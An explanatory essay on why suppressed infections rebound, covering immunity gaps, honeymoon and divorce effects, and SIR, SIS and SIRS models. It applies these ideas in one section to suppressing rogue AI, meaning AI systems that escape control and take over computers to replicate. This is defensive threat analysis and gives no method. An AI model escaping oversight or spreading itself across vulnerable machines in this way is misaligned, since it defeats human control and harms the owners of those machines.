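# Why a suppressed self-spreading threat can rebound past its earlier level, and whether vulnerable computers would accumulate under rogue AI suppression

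## Suppression, thresholds and susceptible hosts

Sri Lanka had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946. Spraying the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT reduced the number to 17 in 1963, 11 of them caught abroad. The government then stopped spraying, and in 1969 the island had 538,000 cases. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) lists this as one of 75 times, in 61 countries, that malaria rose again after a control programme had reduced it.

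Parasites, viruses and some computer programs spread by copying themselves in one host after another, and any of them may return when the effort to suppress it weakens. Often the conditions that sustained a disease before are still there, so it returns to roughly its old level. But during suppression, many hosts who would ordinarily have caught the infection, recovered and become immune remain susceptible. A returning infection may then have more susceptible hosts than it had before control began, in which case it can exceed its earlier level.

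The Sri Lankan figures do not show which of these happened. Half a million cases is far more than 17 but well below the 2.8 million of 1946. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012) estimates 1.5 million cases over 1967 and 1968 together, which still leaves each year well below the 1946 count. It also mentions poor rains in the island's wet zone, where steady rain usually flushes out the streams where mosquitoes breed. The 1946 count is also a doubtful baseline, because the country had malaria epidemics every three to five years.

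### Suppression, elimination and eradication

Suppressing a threat means holding it at a low level through continuing effort, without removing it everywhere. Public health writers usually call this control. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* describes a scale of aims that specialists discussed at a 1997 workshop. Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level. Elimination of an infection brings new cases to zero within a defined area, and eradication permanently brings them to zero worldwide. Extinction goes further, meaning the agent no longer exists even in a laboratory, but Dowdle gives no example of it. Control and elimination both require continued work, which can stop only after eradication. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) lists only two eradicated diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest.

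Anything short of eradication leaves a source from which the threat can return. The source may be a handful of undetected cases, or a reservoir that nobody noticed while the disease was common. Klepac and colleagues recount that a mild variant of rinderpest in wild animals became apparent only near the end of the eradication campaign, and that some people with weak immune systems go on shedding poliovirus for a long time. Neighbours and travellers can also reinfect a country that has cleared its own territory. The World Health Organization estimates that the world had 282 million malaria cases in 2024, and warns that imported cases can easily restart transmission in places like Sri Lanka where suitable mosquitoes remain. Even a small source can be enough. In *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020) simulate a population of one million in which a trickle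 of infection from outside, equivalent to two extra infectious people, reseeds the infection after control.

Even so, a source of infection does not guarantee a resurgence. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier count of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, and could find a later resurgence in only four. Whether a few imported cases die out or start an epidemic depends largely on how many of the hosts around them are susceptible.

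### Reproduction numbers and the threshold

A susceptible host is a person, animal or machine that the threat can infect. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes when every host is susceptible and there is no control. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the same average under current conditions. Infection grows while Rt is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. In *Mathematical models of vaccination*, Scherer and McLean treat R0 as a fixed property of the agent, the host population and their interactions, whereas Rt changes as epidemics use up susceptible hosts and births supply new ones.

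Take an infection with R0 = 5 in a town of 1,000 people who mix at random. While everyone is susceptible, one case leads to 5 and those 5 to 25. Once only 200 people are susceptible, four of every five contacts that could have passed on the infection fall on somebody immune, and each case replaces itself with just one other. In the absence of control,

Rt = R0 × (susceptible hosts ÷ all hosts),

so that here Rt = 5 × 200/1,000 = 1. The number of susceptible hosts at which Rt equals 1 is the threshold, and as a share of the population it is 1/R0. It varies a good deal between diseases. Scherer and McLean give an R0 of 18 for measles in Senegal in 1964, which puts the threshold at about one person in eighteen, and 2.3 for smallpox in West Africa in the 1960s, which puts it above four in ten.

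An epidemic peaks when the number of susceptible people crosses the threshold. People who are already infected keep infecting others, though each now causes less than one new case on average, so the susceptible pool drops below 200 before the epidemic dies down. Births then refill the pool. If the infection persists in this way, Rt rises and falls around 1, and the roughly steady amount of infection when there is no new control is called the endemic level.

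The same arithmetic gives the threshold for herd immunity. If fewer than one host in five may be susceptible, more than four in five must be immune. In general, the immune share must exceed 1 − 1/R0. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, complain that writers use the term loosely to mean this threshold, the share of people who happen to be immune, or the protection that immune people give to those around them. People who have escaped infection only through that protection remain susceptible themselves. Fine and colleagues trace outbreaks of measles and mumps among university students to such young people, who had gained immunity from neither a vaccine nor a childhood infection.

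They also warn against taking the formula too literally, since real populations do not mix at random. Suppose that each case in a high-risk group infects five others in that group, while each case in a low-risk group infects one other in its own. R0 for the whole population is 5, so the formula gives a threshold of 80 percent immunity. Yet immunity in 80 percent of the high-risk group alone would prevent an outbreak. Which people are susceptible can matter as much as their number, and a cluster of unvaccinated families can have an epidemic in a country whose average coverage seems high enough.

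Control measures lower Rt in two quite different ways. A vaccine takes hosts out of the susceptible pool. Distancing and insecticide block transmission but leave the hosts as susceptible as they were, and so they are called non-immunizing controls. Suppose that the town of 1,000, with its 200 susceptible people, adopts a measure of this sort that halves transmission. Rt falls at once from 1 to 0.5 and the infection nearly disappears. Hardly anyone now becomes immune, while children continue to be born, and after some years 300 people are susceptible. Under control Rt is still only 0.75, so that nothing seems amiss. If the town then lifts the measure, Rt jumps to 1.5. The additional 100 people are the immunity gap: extra susceptible hosts who exist because suppression prevented the infections that would have made them immune. (How quickly such a gap opens depends on births and on how long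 immunity lasts.)

Susceptible people can also accumulate under a vaccination programme. If it reaches most children but misses the same minority every year, the missed children are less likely to catch the disease, so more of them remain susceptible and their numbers grow. Klepac and colleagues cite large measles outbreaks in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009 as examples of this build-up.

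### Four reasons for a return

A rebound is any rise in infection after suppression is relaxed or fails, and an overshoot is a rebound that exceeds the earlier endemic level. Cohen and colleagues instead call a return to the baseline a "resurgence" and keep "rebound" for the overshoot, which they describe as hypothetical. Four things can drive a rebound: an immunity gap, a decline in the capacity to control the disease, a change in the threat itself, or an increase in the total number of hosts.

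Ang, Menegale and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing the impact of COVID-19 on the immunity gap*, made a rare attempt to estimate the size of the gap. They studied respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe chest infections in infants, in the Italian region of Lombardy, where COVID-19 restrictions had nearly stopped its circulation in the winter of 2020–2021. They estimate that the share of the population that had never had RSV rose from 1.4 percent in 2018–2019 to 2.3 percent before the 2021–2022 season. Although the rise is less than one percentage point, it means that about three-fifths more people were open to a first infection. The figures come from a model fitted to hospital and surveillance records rather than an antibody survey.

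Weakened control is a much better documented cause of resurgence. Of the 75 malaria resurgences that Cohen and colleagues collected, writers attributed 68 at least partly to a weakened control programme, and the most common reason they gave was a shortage of money. India had about 100,000 cases in 1965, when the American aid that had supplied its DDT ran out. It then fell more than 30 percent short of the insecticide it needed, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases. Such a resurgence can happen without any change in immunity. If control was the only thing keeping the disease down, removing it lets cases return to their level before the programme, which in India was an estimated 100 million a year. Withdrawing control can explain a rise above that level only if the country ends up with less protection than it had before the programme started, for instance because clinics have also closed.

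When a threat changes, its R0 may rise or the tools that used to work against it may fail. Resistance to insecticides or drugs was a factor in 24 of the 75 resurgences. In Afghanistan, where mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT and the programme was already in poor shape, cases rose from under 20,000 in 1970 to 127,000 in 1976. New variants can have the same effect, and they can appear when there is already an immunity gap. Scherer and McLean simulate a programme that vaccinates 85 percent of newborns while a rare vaccine-resistant strain is circulating. After a long lull, the original strain causes an epidemic because unvaccinated people have accumulated. The resistant strain takes over only later, once there are enough vaccinated people to sustain it. The two epidemics would be hard to tell apart from case counts alone.

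A larger host population will produce more cases even if nothing else changes. Nearly a million migrants moved into the Brazilian Amazon in the 1970s, looking for farmland and gold, and malaria rose steeply there late in the decade. Many of the newcomers were susceptible, but they do not count towards an immunity gap because migration, rather than suppression, put them there.

Only the build-up of susceptible hosts through missed infections is an immunity gap, and the malaria review, though large, provides almost no evidence about it. Its scheme of causes has no category for lost immunity, and Cohen and colleagues found in-depth analysis behind only 45 of the 273 suggested causes. Anyone who attributes a rebound to an immunity gap has to exclude the other three explanations, or at least estimate their share. Rates per head account for growth in the number of hosts, laboratory tests can detect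 resistance or a new strain, and programme records show whether control returned at its old strength. Antibody surveys provide direct evidence about immunity, but they are often missing. *Disruption and change in positivity of respiratory pathogen epidemiology in children*, which follows infections in the Chinese city of Guangzhou from 2018 to 2023, mentions a "potential immunity gap" as a common hypothesis for the rebounds after COVID-19 but has no antibody data to test it.

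### A higher peak and a higher total

A rebound can be worse than before in two senses. Its peak can exceed the earlier level, or it can push total cases above what would have occurred without control. For example, a disease might cause a steady 100 cases a year until suppression holds it to 10 a year for five years. If suppression then ends and the sixth year brings 400 cases, the peak is four times the old level, but the six-year total is 450, compared with 600 without control. If the sixth year instead brings 700 cases, the total is 750, and control has caused more infections than it prevented, at least up to that date.

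Hollingsworth and colleagues call this second outcome, in which more infections have occurred since control began than would have occurred without it, the divorce effect. In their models, it occurs with non-immunizing controls but not with vaccination. It also depends on when one stops counting. A large outbreak uses up susceptible hosts, so few infections follow for a while, and the cumulative total may again become lower than it would have been without control. A high peak does harm even when the total is lower, since a hospital that could manage 100 patients in each of six years may not manage 400 in one.

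Hospitals in Lombardy discharged 2,288 RSV patients in 2018–2019, only 53 in 2020–2021, and 2,745 in 2021–2022. The season after restrictions was thus 20 percent larger than the one before the pandemic, but the two later seasons together came to 2,798 patients, far fewer than two ordinary winters would have produced. The 2021–2022 season was also not larger by every measure, since Ang and colleagues estimate that fewer people went to a doctor for flu-like illness due to RSV that season than in 2018–2019. In South Korea, according to *Shifts in Influenza and Respiratory Syncytial Virus Infection Patterns in Korea*, both influenza and RSV returned at unusual times and in different age groups, with no increase in the overall burden of disease.

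### The question about computers

If defenders suppress rogue AI (AI systems that run outside anyone's control and obtain their own computing resources) for many years without removing the last copy, unpatched and poorly monitored computers might accumulate, as susceptible people do when a disease is suppressed. These machines are part of the stock of vulnerable compute, meaning computers that a self-replicating program could reach, break into and run on. Whether this stock grows depends on what makes a machine stop being vulnerable. If owners install patches, which are software updates that close security flaws, mainly because an attack has hit them or someone they know, then fewer attacks lead to fewer patches, and vulnerable machines can accumulate. If manufacturers issue patches on a fixed schedule, or owners scrap old machines, regardless of whether there have been attacks, then suppression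 does not slow the loss of vulnerable machines. And if an owner wipes an infected computer and restores it with the same flaw, the computer is as vulnerable as before, so preventing that infection does not add to the number of vulnerable machines.

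## Theory: how susceptible hosts build up and how large the rebound is

Whether the hosts are people or computers, the number of susceptible ones depends on how quickly new ones arrive and how quickly something removes them. For a disease that leaves lasting immunity, epidemiologists usually keep this account with the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. With births and deaths included, it consists of two equations:

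dS/dt = m(N − S) − βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + m)I

S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people in a population of N, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change per year. Everyone else has recovered and is immune for life. Births add mN people a year, all of them susceptible. People die at the same rate m whatever their state, so mS susceptible people die each year. Subtracting these deaths from births gives the term m(N − S). Each infected person makes β contacts a year that could pass on the infection, and a fraction S/N of these are with susceptible people. There are therefore βSI/N new infections a year, a term that is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. Infected people recover at rate γ, which takes 1/γ years on average. If everyone else is susceptible, one case infects β people a year until the person recovers or dies, which takes 1/(γ + m)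 years on average, so R0 = β/(γ + m).

Hollingsworth and colleagues chose values that resemble a short infection in a human population: one million people, a lifespan of 60 years (m = 1/60 per year), an infection lasting five days (γ = 73 per year) and β = 365 per year. These values give R0 = 5.

At the endemic level, neither number changes. The second equation then gives S/N = (γ + m)/β, which is 1/R0, so one person in five, or 200,000 people, is susceptible. The first equation gives m(N − S) new infections a year, or about 13,300, with about 183 people infected at any moment. The yearly number of infections depends little on how contagious the disease is. Births add 16,700 susceptible people a year, and four-fifths of them eventually catch the infection. Doubling R0 to 10 would raise that share only to nine-tenths.

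### Growth of the susceptible pool

Now suppose that control stops transmission completely. The infection term drops out of the first equation, and the susceptible share s = S/N follows ds/dt = m(1 − s). In words, the immune share shrinks by about one-sixtieth a year, as immune people die and susceptible babies replace them. Starting from the endemic share 1/R0, the solution is

s(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/R0)e^(−mt).

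After one year this gives 213,200 susceptible people. If control then ends, Rt is 5 × 0.2132, or about 1.07. Control has averted about 13,300 infections, and the susceptible pool has grown by 13,200, because nearly everyone who avoided infection is still susceptible. The other hundred or so died of other causes.

In the early years, each year of suppression adds about m(R0 − 1), here 0.067, to Rt on release. The increase is slow because people live a long time. In a population whose members last two years instead of sixty, 12 days of suppression would add the same amount. Immunity that wears off also speeds up the increase, because recovered people become susceptible again before a new generation replaces them.

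### Why the rebound infects about twice the excess

An outbreak that starts with 213,200 susceptible people peaks when they are down to 200,000, but it carries the pool some way below that threshold before it dies out. To find where it ends, ignore births while it lasts and divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + (N/R0)/S. Integrating this shows that the quantity

I + S − (N/R0) ln S

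stays constant throughout the outbreak. Few people are infected at the start or at the end, so S − (N/R0) ln S must have the same value at both times. Plotted against S, this expression is a curve whose lowest point lies at the threshold, N/R0. Close to that point the curve is almost a symmetrical parabola, so two points of equal height lie at almost equal distances on either side. An outbreak that begins 13,200 above the threshold ends about 12,700 below it, after infecting 25,900 people. Roughly half of those infections make up for the ones that control averted, and the other half are additional.

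The first equation also gives the net number of infections that control has averted up to any date. This equals the current excess of susceptible people over the threshold, plus the extra susceptible people who have died uninfected. When an outbreak pushes the pool below the threshold, the excess becomes a deficit, and control has so far caused more infections than it prevented. Births then refill the pool while infection is scarce, and the net number rises back towards zero. In this model, therefore, a short period of suppression mostly postpones infections, and it permanently prevents them only in people who die of other causes before the infection returns.

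That second item matters more over longer periods. The table applies the same formulas to complete suppression lasting one to sixty years, assuming the outbreak begins as soon as suppression ends.

| Years of suppression | Susceptible at release | Rt at release | Infections averted | Infections in the rebound | Rebound ÷ averted | Most people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213,000 | 1.07 | 13,000 | 26,000 | 1.94 | 420 |
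| 5 | 264,000 | 1.32 | 67,000 | 117,000 | 1.75 | 8,500 |
| 10 | 323,000 | 1.61 | 133,000 | 210,000 | 1.57 | 27,000 |
| 20 | 427,000 | 2.13 | 267,000 | 354,000 | 1.33 | 75,000 |
| 40 | 589,000 | 2.95 | 533,000 | 552,000 | 1.03 | 173,000 |
| 60 | 706,000 | 3.53 | 800,000 | 682,000 | 0.85 | 254,000 |

Longer suppression makes the cumulative overshoot smaller but the peak much higher. After 20 years, the rebound infects only a third more people than control had spared, but at its peak 75,000 people are infected at once, about 400 times the endemic level. After 60 years, the rebound can no longer infect more people than control had spared, because control has averted 800,000 infections and only 706,000 people are susceptible. The values in the last column are too low for short periods of suppression, because the number of susceptible people keeps growing while infection slowly recovers.

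### The honeymoon period

Few controls stop transmission completely. Suppose instead that a measure halves it, so that Rt drops from 1 to 0.5. Even a modest measure looks impressive at this stage, since any reduction takes Rt below 1. But halving transmission only raises the threshold from 200,000 susceptible people to 400,000. As long as infection stays negligible, the pool grows along the same curve as before and reaches 400,000 after 60 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 17 years. Infection then begins to grow with the measure still in force, causing an epidemic. Once the oscillations die down, the population has m(N − S) = 10,000 infections a year, only a quarter fewer than before the measure.

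A stronger measure makes this lull longer. By the same formula, the pool reaches its new threshold in under two years if the measure cuts transmission by 10 percent, and in about five years if the cut is 25 percent. If the cut is more than 80 percent, the threshold exceeds the whole population, and the lull lasts as long as the measure does.

McLean and Anderson (1988), in *Measles in developing countries. Part II. The predicted impact of mass vaccination*, named this lull the honeymoon period. They simulated vaccinating 50, 75 or 80 percent of nine-month-old children against measles in a fast-growing population of 200,000, with infection rates at each age taken from blood samples collected in Dakar in 1957. In each case measles became very rare for some years before epidemics resumed, and the wait was longer at higher coverage. Vaccination causes the lull in a slightly different way from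 the halved transmission above. It leaves the threshold unchanged but slows the flow of new susceptible children, so the pool takes longer to refill after an epidemic has lowered it. McLean and Anderson warned that a dramatic fall in measles just after a campaign starts is a poor guide to the campaign's long-run effect.

Vaccination coverage near the level needed for eradication can produce a very convincing honeymoon period. In Scherer and McLean's simulations, where R0 is about 11, permanent elimination requires vaccinating 91 percent of newborns. Vaccinating 85 percent produces a 15-year honeymoon without a single infection. At 70 percent, epidemics become less frequent, but there is no obvious honeymoon.

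Case counts give no warning that susceptible hosts are building up. Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay (2020), in *The honeymoon period after mass vaccination*, analysed vaccines that leave some recipients unprotected, only lower the chance of infection, or wear off. They proved that if the infection persists, the susceptible share of the population always returns to 1/R0, whatever the coverage and whichever way the vaccine fails. This share counts partly protected people in proportion to their remaining risk. During the honeymoon, it changes while the number of infected people, usually the only figure recorded, stays nearly constant. In one of their simulations, with 90 percent coverage and a vaccine that wears off, infection stays below its eventual level for about 50 years. They also point to a possible ten-year honeymoon in whooping cough reports from Massachusetts.

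A better documented case comes from Muyinga, a rural district of Burundi. Measles vaccination began there with a mass campaign in 1981, and a few small outbreaks were followed by a large epidemic in 1988–1989. *A 'post-honeymoon' measles epidemic in Burundi* (Corey and Noymer, 2016) compares measles reports with chickenpox reports. They did not rise together, so a change in reporting is unlikely to explain the epidemic. The paper's model, adapted to the district's population, also produced a large epidemic after a honeymoon period, and the honeymoon lasted longer when vaccination made a larger share of children immune. At 95 percent, measles did not return within 25 years. The fit is approximate. The model puts 59 percent of cases between the ages of one and three, whereas the records show 43 percent, and Corey and Noymer lacked Burundian data on the average age of infection, so they assumed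 one from surveys elsewhere in Africa. Vaccination was still under way when the epidemic struck, so Muyinga is evidence that susceptible hosts build up unnoticed, but not of what happens when control ends.

The available evidence for controls that don't immunize hosts also comes from a simulation. *Short-term and long-term epidemiological impacts of sustained vector control* models dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease, under a permanent reduction in mosquitoes. Monthly infections fall almost to zero and stay there for years, while the share of people with antibodies gradually declines. If the reduction is 70 percent or less, dengue is highly likely to return to its earlier level within 30 years. If it is 80 percent or more, dengue stays suppressed for the full 30 years in most runs.

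### The divorce effect in simulations

A honeymoon epidemic happens during control, and control still reduces total infections over the whole period, but this can change if control ends. Okamoto, Gould and Lloyd (2016) found this in *Integrating Transgenic Vector Manipulation with Clinical Interventions to Manage Vector-Borne Diseases*, when they simulated dengue control with genetically altered mosquitoes. One kind of alteration prevented mosquitoes from carrying the virus, and another left them without viable offspring. In some runs, the method failed partway through because a resistant virus appeared or the mosquito releases stopped. Immunity had declined by then, so unless the programme also vaccinated enough newborns, total infections since the start could temporarily exceed the total with no programme.

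In the 2020 paper, Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd tested whether this outcome depended on the details of a complicated model by looking for it in three simpler ones: the SIR model with births, the same model with seasonal transmission, and a model of hosts and mosquitoes. They measured the outcome by relative cumulative incidence (RCI), the number of infections since control began divided by the number over the same period without control. The divorce effect is an RCI above 1. Because RCI is a ratio, an RCI of 1.1 after ten years represents far more extra infections than an RCI of 1.1 after one.

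In the paper's first simulation, a measure halves transmission for a year and then ends. Infection remains near zero until about a year and a half after the start, when a large outbreak begins. RCI peaks at about 1.4 (about 1.6 in a supplementary plot of the same run) and stays above 1 for roughly two years. It then falls below 1 and oscillates around it in swings that gradually die out.

Peak RCI falls short of the doubling rule's value of about 2 because the outbreak does not all take place at the moment of release. With Rt only a little above 1, infections at first double about every seven weeks, so the outbreak takes months to build up and more months to subside. During that time, the population without control would have continued to have its usual 13,300 infections a year. Suppose the susceptible pool reaches its lowest point, 15,000 below the threshold, two and a quarter years after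 control began. By then there have been 15,000 infections on top of the 30,000 that would have happened anyway, so RCI is 1.5. The ratio falls because the pool stops growing as soon as infection regains its endemic level, long before the outbreak is over. A wait before infection takes off would not lower the ratio by itself, because the pool keeps growing throughout the wait.

Hollingsworth and colleagues derived their own approximation, which also exceeds the simulated RCI for every combination they tried. The error is largest for short controls on infections with R0 below 3, probably again because of slow growth. With R0 = 2, a year of complete suppression raises Rt to less than 1.02 on release, and infection would initially take more than six months to double.

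They then varied R0 up to 20 and the duration of a perfect control from one month to 35 years. Every control that lasted less than 20 years produced a divorce effect, with a peak excess of 20 to 60 percent. Avoiding the effect took decades of control, and longer when R0 was lower. This agrees reasonably well with the arithmetic behind the table, in which the rebound stops exceeding the averted infections after a little over 40 years when R0 is 5 and after about 20 years when R0 is 20.

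Under weaker controls, the honeymoon may end before the control does. With R0 = 5, the strength of the measure hardly affects the size of the divorce effect if control lasts less than about five years, since nearly any measure suppresses the infection for that long. If a weak measure continues for longer, an epidemic breaks out while the measure is still in force and infects many of the susceptible people. Lifting the measure afterwards does less harm only because those infections have already happened.

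### Seasons, mosquitoes and the date of release

When transmission varies over the year, when control ends matters more than how long it lasted. In the seasonal SIR model with R0 = 10, transmission varies by only 2 percent above and below its average, yet one year of control leads to a peak RCI of about 1.7 if it ends on day 515 and about 1.4 if it ends on day 700. Extending control by another year often makes little difference. The best time to stop is shortly after the seasonal peak in transmission, because the infection then returns when conditions are less favourable for its spread.

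The mosquito model gives the most striking peak. In this model, insecticide halves the average lifespan of mosquitoes for one year. No seasonal outbreak occurs for two years, but in the third year an outbreak peaks at about eight times the level of the seasonal outbreaks before control. RCI rises to about 1.5 and stays above 1 until the seventh year. For decades afterwards, further large outbreaks, several years apart, each push it above 1 again. For hospitals, the eightfold peak is more serious than the 50 percent excess in total infections.

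In an independent model of dengue, the rebound has a milder effect on total infections. *Transmission Dynamics of the Four Dengue Serotypes in Southern Vietnam* simulates a programme that halves the number of mosquitoes for two years. The programme reduces total dengue infections by 96 percent over five years and 20 percent over ten, but it makes no difference over fifteen, because higher incidence after the programme cancels the early gain. At none of these three dates does the total exceed what it would have been without the programme. The total is measured at only a few points, however, so a temporary excess at some other date remains possible. Unlike the 2020 mosquito model, this one follows four types of dengue virus.

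A better schedule might avoid the problem. Hollingsworth and colleagues tried three ways of distributing twelve months of control, one month at a time, in the seasonal SIR model. None relaxes control in stages.

- A month of control every year, when transmission is highest, works well in the first year. The outbreaks between treatments then grow larger than they were before the programme, and a divorce effect follows when it ends.
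- A month of control whenever 200 people in the million are infected keeps the total lower for as long as the programme lasts. But the treatments have to come at ever shorter intervals, and all twelve are gone within four years. The outbreak afterwards is larger than under the yearly plan.
- In the third plan, a computer searches for the date of each treatment that will keep the later peak in RCI as low as possible. This almost removes the divorce effect, but chiefly by placing most of the treatments after an outbreak has peaked, when they do little. Large outbreaks continue every year.

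The running account shows why the third plan has to be so ineffective. When a control doesn't immunize people, the excess susceptible people are those whose infections it averted, so over a few years a plan can avoid building up an excess only by averting few infections.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

These results come from models in which people mix evenly and control starts and stops instantly. Hollingsworth and colleagues relaxed several of the models' other assumptions and found that the divorce effect still occurred when immunity wore off (a peak RCI of about 1.45), when the population grew or shrank, and when the control shortened infections, as a drug might, instead of blocking transmission. It also appeared in a model with realistic contacts between age groups, where RCI rose above 1 for preschool children, schoolchildren and adults. All of these models include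 lasting or temporary immunity. In SIS models, where recovery leaves no immunity, preventing an infection cannot add to the susceptible pool in the same way.

Imported infections can prevent the effect, but only in large numbers. The number of infectious visitors would have to rise from two to roughly the endemic level, which is 183 infected people in the non-seasonal model.

Vaccination is the important exception, because it can lead to a higher peak while still lowering total infections. When a programme vaccinates half of all newborns for one year and then stops, later outbreaks exceed the endemic level, but RCI never rises above 1. Each vaccinated child is an infection averted without any addition to the susceptible pool, and one such year makes about 8,300 children immune. To cancel that benefit, later outbreaks would have to push the susceptible pool more than 8,300 below its threshold,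 and the programme disturbs the system too little for that to happen.

Hollingsworth and colleagues regard measures such as insecticide and distancing as stopgaps, worth using if a vaccine is close or if the effort can continue for decades. They ask officials to plan in advance how a programme will end. Trials of mosquito control against dengue have lasted from five months to ten years, long enough to leave a community more susceptible than before. The researchers therefore want trial participants to be told of this risk before they consent, and monitoring to continue after the trial ends.

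They had no proof from a real outbreak. Researchers seldom count total infections from the start of control, and dengue varies so much from year to year that a moderate excess would be hard to see. Control also tends to collapse during wars and natural disasters, which disrupt record-keeping and raise infections in other ways. In 2020, they expected that the end of COVID-19 restrictions would allow the theory to be tested on other infections.

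## Theory: when a rebound does not overshoot

The overshoot in these models depends on infection leaving people immune for at least a while. Without immunity, the SIR model becomes the SIS model, in which people who recover are immediately susceptible again. *Epidemics on social networks* (2013) recommends it for bacterial infections such as meningitis and venereal disease, and it also fits a computer whose owner wipes it and restores it with the same flaw. If births and deaths are left out, everyone is either infected or susceptible, so that S = N − I and a single equation is enough:

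dI/dt = βI(N − I)/N − γI

R0 is now β/γ. Infection stops growing when the susceptible share has dropped to 1/R0, so the endemic level is 1 − 1/R0 of hosts, or 800,000 people in a million when R0 = 5. The growth rate is positive below this level and zero at it. Because the growth rate depends only on I, infection slows as it approaches the endemic level and cannot pass it. In an SIR epidemic, by contrast, the number of infected people may be far above the endemic level when the susceptible share reaches 1/R0.

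The rebound can still be fast. If each infection lasts five days, two infected people become 400,000 in about 16 days, and six days later infection is within 1 percent of its endemic level. But ten years of suppression leave no more people susceptible than ten weeks do, because everyone infected at the start recovers within weeks and nobody is immune.

New infections per day do overshoot briefly. They peak when half the hosts are infected, and with R0 = 5 that peak is 56 percent above the endemic rate, although the number of infected hosts is still below its endemic level. The cumulative number of infections always stays below what it would have been without control. This is because a host has to recover before it can be infected again, so total infections equal total recoveries plus any change in the number infected, and when fewer hosts than usual are infected, fewer recover.

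### Immunity that fades

Many infections fall between these extremes, leaving an immunity that later fades. In the SIRS model, recovered people become susceptible again at a rate w, so that immunity lasts 1/w years on average:

dS/dt = w(N − S − I) − βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

At the endemic level, the susceptible share is again 1/R0 and the infected share is (1 − 1/R0) × w/(γ + w), so infection is more common when immunity fades faster. The table applies these equations to a five-day infection with R0 = 5, assuming that complete suppression continues until all one million people are susceptible and then ends abruptly.

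| Average duration of immunity | Infected at the endemic level | Infected at the peak of the rebound | Peak ÷ endemic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SIS) | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 day | 667,000 | 667,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 days | 400,000 | 530,000 | 1.3 |
| 50 days | 73,000 | 484,000 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 10,800 | 479,000 | 44 |

The peak varies little from the third row down. The ratio rises mainly because longer immunity lowers the endemic level that the peak is compared with.

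*Oscillation in the SIRS model* (Marenduzzo, Brown and colleagues, 2025) derives when infection returns smoothly to its endemic level and when it first swings above and below that level. In the paper's approximation, which applies close to the endemic level, this depends only on R0 and on how long immunity lasts compared with infection. For R0 = 5, the formula predicts swings once immunity lasts more than about one-seventh as long as infection, or about 17 hours for a five-day illness. If immunity lasts only slightly longer than that, the swings are too small to notice, as the row for one day shows.

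Susceptible people also accumulate much faster when immunity fades. If immunity lasts a year on average, one year of complete suppression raises the susceptible share from 20 to about 71 percent, a rise that took sixty years when births were the only source of susceptible people. The rebound then peaks at more than twenty times the endemic level. But the rebound causes more infections than suppression averted only if suppression lasts less than about eight months. This limit was about 0.7 of a lifespan in the model with births, and here the duration of immunity replaces the lifespan. Most people who avoid infection for more than eight months would have been susceptible again by then even if they had been infected.

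The swings die out in the basic SIRS model, but they can persist in more realistic versions. Marenduzzo and colleagues varied the rates at random and found repeated sharp outbreaks separated by quiet periods. They argue that this explains the waves of the omicron variant of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom. There were eight, about ten weeks apart, with four to five times as many cases at the peaks as in the troughs. From the timing they infer that immunity lasted about ten weeks, though this estimate depends on the model being right. In *Oscillations in SIRS model with distributed delays* (2009), swings also persist if the durations of infection and immunity each vary little from person to person, and they are larger when R0 is higher or immunity is longer relative to infection. For an infection that behaves like this, a rebound above the average of earlier years may be no larger than an ordinary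 wave, so it should be compared with earlier peaks.

### Why vaccination avoids the divorce effect

Whether a rebound overshoots depends as much on how a control works as on the immunity that follows infection. Hollingsworth and colleagues found no divorce effect with immunizing controls, even when protection was fairly short-lived. With vaccination, the tally of averted infections also includes people whom the vaccine still protects. Ending a vaccination programme doesn't immediately remove anyone's protection, whereas ending distancing exposes everyone it shielded at once.

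People given a short-lived vaccine also eventually become susceptible again, but at different times. The susceptible pool therefore tends to rise past the threshold gradually, and infection can start growing before a large excess builds up. This is probably why the cumulative total stays low even when the vaccine is short-lived.

It does not guarantee small outbreaks. Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay compared vaccines that have the same effect on R0 but fail in different ways, each given to 90 percent of newborns. A vaccine that protects some recipients for life and others not at all led to fairly small swings around the new endemic level. One that protects everyone temporarily led to the fifty-year honeymoon, followed by much larger swings.

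### Chance extinction and reintroduction

A rebound also needs infection to start from. In equations like those above, infection never dies out completely. In the simulated million people with R0 = 5, a year without transmission would cut the 183 infected people to a fraction of one person with 29 zeros after the decimal point, and this fraction would start growing again as soon as control ended. Hollingsworth and colleagues added their trickle of infection from outside to deal with this well-known weakness. In reality, the number of infected people is a whole number and can reach zero. Once the last infected person recovers without infecting anyone, the infection has been eliminated, and susceptible hosts can accumulate without causing a rebound until somebody brings the infection back.

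Small populations can lose an infection by luck alone. Forien, Pang and Pardoux (2021), in *Recent Advances in Epidemic Modeling*, compare the average number of infected people at the endemic level with the size of its random fluctuations, which is about √(N/R0). If the average is less than three times the fluctuation, the number will probably hit zero before long. The population at which the two sides balance is

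N = 9 ÷ [ε²(1 − 1/R0)²R0],

where ε is the duration of infection divided by the lifespan. For measles they put this critical size at a few million people, although the rates they use give about ten million. Either figure fits the history they cite: before vaccination, measles was always present in the United Kingdom but died out quickly in Iceland, until infected visitors brought it back. Well above the critical size, as *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains, an infection may fluctuate around its endemic level for a very long time before it disappears.

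By this formula, the infection in the 2020 simulations would need a population of about 54 million to persist. In an isolated population of one million, it would soon die out even without control, because the average number of infected people (183) is smaller than the typical fluctuation (about 450). The overshoot in those simulations therefore depends entirely on infection arriving from elsewhere. SIS infections persist much more easily because so many hosts carry them at any moment. With R0 = 5, the formula gives a critical size of three hosts, which shouldn't be taken literally but shows how large the difference is.

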